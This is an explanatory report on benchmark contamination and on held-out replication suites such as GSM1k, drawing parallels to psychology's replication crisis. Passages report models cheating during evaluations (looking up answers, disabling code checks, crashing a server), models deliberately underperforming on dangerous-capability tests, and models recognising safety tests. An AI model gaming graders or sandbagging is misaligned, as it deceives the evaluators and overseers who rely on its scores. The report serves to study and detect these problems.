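# Held-out replication suites as a defense against targeted optimization on AI capability evaluations

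## Test scores, test gaming and the replication reforms in psychology

A held-out replication suite is a set of test tasks for AI models that evaluators build to match a well-known set and keep secret from the companies whose models they test. It helps detect one kind of inflated score. A developer who can see a test's tasks, or who competes on its results, can raise a model's score without equally improving the ability the test is meant to measure. If the score falls on fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty, part of the original score was probably specific to the old tasks.

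Held-out replication suites have a precedent in psychology. In the 2010s, psychologists repeated published experiments with new participants, and many of the effects were smaller or absent. Three practices from the reforms of that period have rough counterparts in AI testing: confirming a result on new material, registering the analysis in advance, and having outsiders repeat the work.

### From tasks to a score

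A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as answer chemistry questions or repair faulty software. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed suites of tasks with a rule for marking each one. MMLU, for many years the best-known benchmark for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. For programming tasks, a script usually runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

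The score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget used to test the model. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, report that Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU under one common harness than under two others because of tiny differences in how the prompts were laid out. Scores from different harnesses may therefore not be comparable.

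Those 14,042 questions represent a much larger pool of questions that users might ask the model. The score is useful only to the extent that it predicts how well the model would answer questions from that pool.

AI benchmark results can have serious consequences for individual methods and for the whole field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the main way to justify a new method, which now largely has to beat the best existing score. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the AI methods of the day could not beat simple statistics on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defense research agency DARPA, and this helped cause a long shortage of AI funding.

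Investors also follow benchmark scores. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes chief executives reciting MMLU scores to shareholders and news of an underdog's results on reasoning benchmarks shaking stock markets. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports.

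Governments have started running their own tests. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that will test models on data their developers cannot access, starting with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Some developers also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A model that becomes good enough at helping with biological weapons, for example, needs stricter protection before release. This gives these developers an incentive to have their models score low, which is a different problem from the one held-out suites address here.

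### What counts as targeted optimization

Targeted optimization is any choice in training, selection or reporting that raises the score on one suite by more than it raises the ability the suite is meant to measure. This is normally a public suite, meaning one whose tasks developers can see or whose scores they compete on. For example, a developer might train a model on reworded copies of the test questions, or try many prompts and report the best result. Hardt compares this to cramming for an exam, because the worse of two models may score higher if it prepared better for the test.

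Contamination, which overlaps with targeted optimization, occurs when test tasks, their answers or close copies reach a model's training data. Developers train on more internet text than anyone can read through, and popular benchmarks are on the internet, so much of the contamination is plausibly accidental. Leech and colleagues catalogue 44 questionable practices and mark which of them could happen by accident. Ordinary training on the test set could, but rewording test items and then training on them could not. The distinction matters for blame, but a held-out suite cannot show whether contamination was deliberate, because the score falls on fresh tasks in either case.

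A model can cheat during a test without any decision by its developer. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that evaluates AI models, define such cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They searched CAISI's records and found models looking up answers online, disabling checks meant to catch faulty code, and crashing a server they were supposed to break into by a specific route. Cheating accounted for well under 1% of logged attempts on most of the suites they list, but at least 4.8% on one internal cybersecurity suite.

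A held-out suite stops a model from looking up the answers, because nobody has published them. But if its grading script has the same flaw as the public suite's, the model can exploit the flaw on both, and the two scores will agree.

A model's gap is its score on the public suite minus its score on the held-out suite, in percentage points. Suppose a model solves 85% of the public tasks and 77% of the held-out ones, a gap of 8 points. Some of that gap may only mean that the held-out tasks are harder. To check, evaluators can run reference models known not to have been fitted to the public suite, for instance because their training ended before it existed. If those models drop by 5 points, the model under suspicion has an adjusted gap of 3 points left to explain.

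### What went wrong in psychology

Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold should limit false alarms to one in twenty, but the limit no longer holds if researchers analyse the same data in several ways and report the analysis that gives a p-value below 0.05. This is called p-hacking, and people can do it without realising that they are doing anything wrong.

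*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrated a false positive with an experiment whose conclusion could not be true. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their own birth date and their father's age. When adjusted for father's age, the results showed that students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040).

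Every statement in that account was accurate, but it left out most of what mattered. The researchers had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked participants ten other questions and could have used several of the answers in the analysis. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was not significant (p = .33).

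The same authors then simulated thousands of experiments in which no effect existed. Freedom to choose between two outcome measures, or to average them, raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.5%. Combining four common freedoms of this kind raised it to 61%.

Selective reporting across studies does similar damage. If twenty teams test an effect that does not exist, on average one will get a significant result by luck. If only that team publishes, readers will see a finding that looks solid and never hear of the nineteen failures. Simmons and colleagues proposed rules for disclosing how researchers collected and analysed their data, but conceded that these rules could not expose unreported experiments.

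*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was the first large attempt to measure how much of the literature was affected. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review each plan, and registered the plans publicly before starting. While 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, only 36% of the replications did. The average effect size fell by about half, from 0.40 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

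Bad luck in the replications cannot explain a drop that large. On average, they had a 92% chance (their statistical power) of detecting an effect of the originally reported size if it existed. If all 97 significant original studies had reported their effects accurately, about 89 replications should have succeeded, but 35 did.

Later work has found similar results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology and neighbouring fields. About 49% replicated by the significance criterion, and the median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

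A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, since a replication can fail by chance or because it differed from the original in some way that mattered. Results also tend to weaken somewhat when people retest only the ones that came out well. The same is true of the top score on a leaderboard, which is partly luck and will tend to fall a little on a retest even if the developer did nothing wrong.

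### The three practices and what each would check

The held-out suite corresponds to replication with fresh data. In machine learning, the idea is older than the crisis in psychology. Statisticians had always advised researchers to lock test data away, but according to Hardt, practitioners put it on the internet for everyone instead. A held-out suite follows the statisticians' advice. It checks whether a score carries over to new tasks of the same kind, so it can expose training on the public tasks, whether through copies, paraphrases or prolonged tuning against the public score. It is the only one of the three practices that bears directly on what happened during training.

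Preregistration is a dated, unchangeable record of the test and analysis plan, made before the results are known. Medicine adopted it first, and psychology took it up during the replication crisis. Some psychology journals also have the plan peer reviewed before any data exist, a format called Registered Reports. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains that the commitment limits p-hacking and distinguishes testing a hypothesis from searching for one. For a capability evaluation, the plan would name the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the size of gap that counts as a finding. A developer who registered such a plan could no longer run ten configurations and publish only the best. Outside evaluators need the same constraint, because an evaluator hoping to expose a famous company can analyze the data in as many ways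 as a psychologist hoping for a publication. Preregistration cannot undo the effects of earlier training on the test.

In a re-run, someone other than the developer repeats a reported evaluation on the same tasks. In psychology's most ambitious version, many laboratories repeat one experiment at once. A re-run checks whether the reported score is real and whether it depended on an unusual harness or a lucky draw. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish scores for programming agents with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling used. But a model that has memorised the answers will produce them again in a re-run, so a successful re-run is no evidence that the model was not trained on the test.

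### Where the analogy strains

*Perspectives on machine learning* (2021) cited psychology's replication crisis to warn that engineers may waste effort chasing benchmarks they cannot reach. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compared the two fields in detail and found shared faults, including claims that are hard to refute because researchers don't disclose key steps. Its title refers to the danger that each field may adopt the other's methods without understanding their limits. For held-out suites, the differences between the two fields matter at least as much as the similarities.

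Psychology's reforms constrain the researcher. The students who listened to the Beatles had no stake in the outcome and had not trained for it. In AI, the company that builds the model can train it on the test, often runs the test itself, and then announces the result. Leech and colleagues list this self-certification among the root causes of inflated scores.

AI companies' incentives differ from psychologists' in kind as well as in strength. A psychologist wants publications, and a significant result helps to get them, but the psychologist is also supposed to want to know whether the effect exists. Simmons and colleagues assumed that the vast majority of researchers strive for honesty, and blamed self-serving readings of ambiguous evidence. They said their rules would not help against deliberate deception. A company wants customers, investment and attention. Leech and colleagues argue that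 training on the test set may serve a business's ends but cannot serve a scientist's. They see nothing wrong in itself with a business doing so, and object only to scientific claims based on the results. They don't estimate how common the practice is. Still, a safeguard designed for people who fool themselves may work poorly against people with a commercial reason to get around it.

Developers may also know that a retest is coming. A psychologist can do little to make a nonexistent effect appear in somebody else's laboratory, but a developer who knows roughly what the held-out tasks look like can train on thousands of similar ones, which raises scores on both the public and held-out suites. The gap between the two scores then closes whether the model has made real progress or has learned the test's format and little that is useful elsewhere.

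A replication in psychology typically reuses the original materials with new participants, whereas a held-out suite tests the same model on new tasks. A suite with few tasks is therefore as uninformative as a study with few participants. The new tasks can also differ in difficulty from the old ones, even when both sets are written to the same recipe. Hardt points out that accuracy figures do not replicate from one dataset to another even when the datasets are similar, although the ranking of models usually did in the years when image recognition dominated the field. A lower score on a new suite should therefore be expected by default, and only the gap that remains after adjusting for difficulty can be evidence against a developer.

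Repeating an experiment is easier for AI evaluators than for psychologists, who must recruit and pay people each time. Vaccaro notes that in experiments with AI agents, testing one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. Long programming tasks cost more. Cheap runs help anyone searching for a flattering configuration just as much. AI systems may also change between tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the threats to repeating a study, along with studies that omit the model version or settings. An evaluator who gets a lower score six months later must first establish that the model is the same.

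## How a developer can fit a model to one set of tasks

A developer can fit a model to a public suite by training it on the suite's tasks or similar ones, by testing many versions and publishing the best, or by choosing a favourable harness and leaving out bad results. Training on the suite's own tasks can produce a gap of tens of points between scores on the public suite and a held-out one, but training on similar tasks may produce no gap.

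### Training on the tasks or on copies of them

Language models learn by predicting the next word of their training text. If a test question and its answer appear in that text, the model may later reproduce the answer without working it out. A little exposure may be enough. Leech and colleagues cite a case in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra improved from 74.4% to 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, after a single exposure to the test.

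Developers can search their training data for passages that match test items and delete them, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work showing that paraphrased items get past such filters. Test content also enters training data through datasets that other people derived from a benchmark. Leech and colleagues add that a developer may, without ever noticing, train on the output of another model that was trained on the test, or on conversations in which users pasted test questions.

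Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for memorised test items in four base models, which have been trained on raw text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. For each question in 20 benchmarks, they gave the model a few solved examples followed by the question, the usual way to test a base model. They switched off the software's usual stop after an answer, and the models went on to write more questions and answers in the same format. The researchers then checked whether these were other items from the same test, none of which were in the input. They counted a match only if the model had reproduced the full question, all the answer options and the correct answer, ignoring capitals and spacing.

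ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including the reference solutions and a misspelling of "example" as "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80% of GSM8K (grade-school maths) and 35% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval. The models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced less than 10% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

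This method misses items that a model has learned but doesn't reproduce, and it can also give false positives. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has just seen one sentence can produce the other. All four models produced about 13% or 14% of WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of contamination.

They then rescored the models with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's fell from 80.0 to 75.0. The other two models lost 1.5 points or less, and about a third of that came from the WinoGrande matches, which the averages still include.

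The rescoring is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the model would have failed every item it had seen. It lowers ERNIE's score on GSM8K from 91% to 17%, but the gap on a held-out version of GSM8K would probably be smaller than 74 points. ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not reproduce is a better guide. The last two columns below show its accuracy on the questions it reproduced and on those it did not, calculated by dividing its correct answers in each group by the size of the group.

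| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Original score | Score with reproduced items marked wrong | Accuracy on reproduced items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (six items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE correctly answered 76% of the questions it could recite and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE seems to have been about as good as they were once the memorised questions are excluded. On a held-out suite of equal difficulty, it would have scored about 9 points lower than it did on the public test. The same calculation gives a drop of about 5 points on GSM8K and 1 on OpenBookQA. These estimates are too low if ERNIE had also seen questions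 that it did not recite. They could also be too high if the recited questions were easier than the others, or too low if they were harder.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the public tasks has leaked, and the model solves leaked tasks at a rate *q* and fresh ones at a rate *p*. The gap between its scores on public and fresh tasks is then *f*(*q* − *p*). For GPQA-Main, this is 0.346 × (0.76 − 0.50) = 0.09. On an easy suite, the gap can be small even if nearly every task has leaked, because a model that solves 97% of fresh tasks can gain at most 3 points by memorising.

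Test content can also reach a model during later training. Terminal-Bench is a suite of command-line tasks whose grading scripts apply some rules that are not in the model's instructions. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker reported that these hidden rules appeared as if they were part of the instructions in 23% of attempts by Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. Qin and colleagues repeated the test on a newer version of the suite, and an automatic judge found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and in 1 of 63 for K3.

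One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When Schaeffer and Räuker asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the grading script checks. A model might guess those ranges from general knowledge of music theory. They also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model still followed the hidden rule, which is harder to explain as a guess.

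### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI assembled in 2024, was the standard test of programming agents until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination and faulty grading. It has 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision and urges other developers to stop reporting scores too.

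The projects are public, and so are the fixes that human programmers wrote. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to draw out anything they remembered. All three reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. This is good evidence that the models had seen parts of the test, but OpenAI does not give the number of tasks affected, so the results don't show how many points the models gained.

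The grading was also faulty. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify. That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the suite, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

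The two problems make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included the software release that introduced an unstated parameter. On tasks like these, a contaminated model can outscore a more capable model that wasn't trained on the answer.

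Flaws in the original suite complicate a comparison with a held-out one. Evaluators who write a new suite will try to avoid them, which makes the new tasks easier for an uncontaminated model and hides part of the gap between a contaminated model's scores on the two suites. Reference models can correct for this. OpenAI recommended a different public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found rarer and milder contamination, and called for more privately written tests.

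### Training on similar tasks or on the test's format

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train for the test. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents. The developers compared these tasks with 3,251 test items, including those of three versions of Terminal-Bench, and looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such screening addresses copying but not training tasks that merely resemble the test, which many developers would see no reason to remove.

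Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first appeared in 2024). It includes adding multiple-choice questions to the training text and choosing the mixture of training data that does best on benchmarks. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but worry that it spoils comparisons between models trained this way to different degrees.

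They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. To allow for differences in the computing power used in training, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *C* is the computing power, *c* is the level below which models score no better than chance, *r* is that chance score, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

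Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, which means they briefly trained it further on chosen material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers also created the advantage themselves by fine-tuning copies of older models. These copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference. Another experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks that normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage on either. But when the researchers listed the options and asked the model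 to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models pulled ahead by about as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the change.

It is debatable how much of the lost advantage was spurious. Working through 600,000 maths problems probably teaches a model some maths as well as what a GSM8K question looks like. On that view, the newer models really were better at grade-school maths, and the older ones needed little compute to catch up. This objection is weaker for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the training material used there consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

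A held-out suite may fail to detect any of this, since practice with MMLU-style questions raises scores on new questions as well as old ones. Comparing the model with reference models will not help, because there is no gap between its scores on old and new questions to adjust.

Wang and Heckel provide more direct evidence of the blind spot. They devised a way to familiarise a model with a test using one solved example and the test's questions, without their answers. The model answers each question repeatedly, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other teams had trained further in mathematical reasoning. On average, the reported scores of those versions were 27 points higher than the original's. After every model had been through the procedure, the lead nearly disappeared, except that DeepSeek-R1-Distill,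 which had learned from a stronger model, stayed ahead.

They also split MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into random halves, ran the procedure on one half and tested on the other. The models scored only slightly lower on the half they had not practised on, so practice on one set of questions helped nearly as much on fresh questions of the same type. However, MATH-500 is public, and a model that had already memorised it would have scored higher on both halves.

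Qin and colleagues are more hopeful about what new tasks can reveal. They describe a drop in score on altered or freshly written tasks as the typical sign that a developer optimized for a benchmark without its test items. They re-ran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Without a reference model, nobody can tell how much of each drop occurred because the altered tasks were harder. If the drops do reflect optimization, it was for the original tasks in particular, since a general skill at DeepSWE-style tasks would have survived the changes.

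Evaluators can test for the effect of format by changing it, but then the new suite no longer matches the public one, and a drop in scores is harder to interpret. They can also fine-tune all the models equally, but for a commercial model they need the developer's cooperation.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Developers usually finish a project with several versions of a model. If they test all of them on the public suite and report only the highest score, luck will inflate that score even when the versions are equally good.

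The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions at once without requiring them to publish all the results. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had 43 including those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

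Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model on an ordinary benchmark of 500 tasks, and each version would solve 50% of all possible tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. If the scores are independent, the highest will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, above the true value. The returns from testing more versions diminish quickly. The highest score is on average 1.3 points too high with two versions, 3.4 with ten and 5.6 with a hundred.

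In practice, the versions attempt the same 500 tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 2.2 points.

Luck of this kind doesn't carry over to new tasks, so on average the whole excess will appear as a gap between the original score and the held-out score. But versions usually differ in ability too, so choosing the best one is partly good engineering. If true ability varies between versions as much as luck does, and the errors are independent, the winner of 27 will score 6.3 points above the average version. Half of that lead will come from real ability and will carry over to the held-out suite.

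Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the companies' private versions, so they ran their own experiment. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' ratings had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated roughly 20 points too high.

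The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The simulated versions also differed in quality, so luck explains only part of the gain.

Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. They asked the Arena's organizers about it in November 2024, and the next month the organizers published a policy promising to sample models consistently. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

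Private testing also gives a company training data, because the more models it enters, the more user prompts it sees. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks Arena ratings, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. This is again training for the format, and a held-out set of Arena prompts would probably not expose it.

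### Choosing the harness and the results to report

A developer can also raise a score by changing the test conditions instead of the model. According to Marie, the SWE-agent researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points this way. Such improvements are legitimate and often useful to customers, but they make comparisons misleading when a company tunes the harness for its own model and takes its competitors' scores from somewhere else.

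Marie found many borrowed numbers in the comparison tables that accompanied four major model releases around the start of September 2026, and some of the numbers disagreed. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% and Meta 68.3%. Bias alone is a poor explanation, because Meta's figure for its competitor's model was much higher than Anthropic's on one benchmark and lower on the other. Marie suspects that the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budget or scoring differed.

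Leech and colleagues give examples of comparisons that favoured the company reporting them. When Google launched Gemini, it compared a Gemini score based on the majority vote of 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score that used no voting. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Requiring everyone to use the same prompt would not fully solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another.

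A favourable harness raises scores on both the public and held-out suites, so it leaves little or no gap if evaluators use it for both. Evaluators can also get a false alarm if they subtract their own held-out score from the developer's published score. For example, if their harness resembled Anthropic's for AutomationBench and the published figure was Meta's, they would find a 23-point gap for Opus 5 even if the two suites contained identical tasks. To avoid this, they need to run both suites themselves in the same harness.

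Selective reporting can make even a useless model look impressive. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on the test data of HELM-lite, a public collection of ten benchmarks. The models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one set of experiments, they trained each model on nine of the benchmarks and left out the tenth.

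A 69-million-parameter model trained on nine benchmarks beat the best public leaderboard score on all of them. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, for example, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 80.9%. In translation, it scored 73.8 on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation, while the leading model scored 26.2. But it scored 0% on OpenBookQA, which it had not trained on, while the leading model scored 97.2%. A company that published only the first nine results would appear to have the best model.

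Other runs gave similar results. T5-small averaged 87.9% on the benchmarks it had trained on and 5.3% on the one left out. When Hasan and colleagues trained a model on MMLU alone, it scored 89.7% on MMLU and less than 3% on each of the other nine benchmarks.

The left-out benchmark, however, was a different kind of test rather than a matched held-out suite. Guessing would score about 25% on OpenBookQA, so a model with 0% was not answering in the required form. Fresh MMLU questions would have been a fairer comparison. If the 69-million-parameter model had fallen to guessing level on those, the gap between its scores on the original and fresh questions would have been more than 60 points. That is close to the worst case, because a commercial model has real ability to answer questions it hasn't memorized.

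### When a low score is the goal

Developers who want a low score, as some may on tests of dangerous capabilities, can produce a negative gap. A model that holds back when it recognises such a test will do better on held-out tasks that it fails to recognise. For instance, a score of 30% on the public suite and 45% on the held-out suite gives a gap of −15 points. Evaluators will miss this if they look only for positive gaps, and they will see no gap if the model recognises the type of test and holds back on both suites. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory, had found signs of such recognition in tests of misaligned behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of how far models recognise a test and adjust their responses, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%.

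## Building a secret task set that matches a public one

A held-out suite works as a check only if a model with no exposure to the public suite would score about the same on both. Evaluators can get close to this by writing new tasks with the same procedure used for the public ones. They seldom match the difficulty exactly, so they also need to measure the remaining difference with reference models and make sure neither suite has more faulty tasks than the other.

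### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The best-documented example is GSM1k, a held-out counterpart to GSM8K that the data-labelling company Scale AI made in 2024. OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, and it contains word problems that a schoolchild could solve with basic arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how GSM1k was built.

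Scale's annotators wrote every problem without help from language models, to avoid bringing in contaminated text. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and wrote a new one needing the same number of solution steps. The requested numbers of steps followed the distribution in GSM8K, which the researchers estimated by counting the calculations marked in its published solutions. This count is a rough measure of difficulty, because the solutions don't mark calculations consistently and a problem with more steps isn't always harder.

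The drafts then went through three layers of review. Trusted annotators checked that each problem was correct, properly formatted and no harder than school level. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded it if their answer differed. A separate team audited the remaining problems for quality. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after the second solving and 1,375 after the audit.

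The last step was to match the size of the answers, since language models do worse with large numbers even when a problem is otherwise identical. The new problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded another 170 problems to bring the two distributions closer together, leaving 1,205.

Scale had discarded a third of its draft problems by the end of the second solving. Some presumably had wrong answers, but others may have been ambiguous or hard enough that a careful solver got them wrong. If GSM8K was screened less strictly, GSM1k would be slightly easier, which would hide a small gap between scores on the two.

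Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways. In one, they showed annotators sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. None of the 19 annotators had written any of the problems. They picked the GSM1k problem in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against the 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least that high about 6% of the time, so any difference that gave the new problems away was subtle.

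Problems can look alike and still differ in difficulty, so the researchers also had 14 annotators solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. On average, they solved 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that the new problems were no harder, but with so few annotators, the difference could easily be due to chance. The exercise also rewards speed, whereas the models' scores depend only on accuracy.

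The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed. Their scores on the two suites were nearly the same. But models that old can solve only a few percent of such problems, so a difference between the suites would be hard to detect.

### Which models did worse on GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues ran both GSM8K and GSM1k themselves, with the same prompts and settings, so the gaps in scores cannot come from a developer's favourable test setup. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

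Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did better on GSM8K than on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker form of the same pattern. A consistent pattern across a family is more convincing than one model's drop, because luck would push some versions up and others down. Many of the little-known models tested from near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on the new problems.

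Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no gap between their scores on the public GSM8k and the secret GSM1k. Some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k, which fits the suspicion that it was slightly easier.

A model could show a gap and still be capable of arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is over 25 times its size.

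To see whether memorisation explained the gaps, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract reports 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger relationship.

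There were some exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b assigned the test text the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability and had almost no gap. Their developers had published the training data and reported that it contained a handful of GSM8K problems, so a little contamination doesn't necessarily inflate a score.

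Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination probably does not fully explain the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores. They suggest that some developers trained on data resembling GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Keeping the best-scoring version would produce a gap, but training on similar data would do so only if that data resembled GSM8K more closely than GSM1k does.

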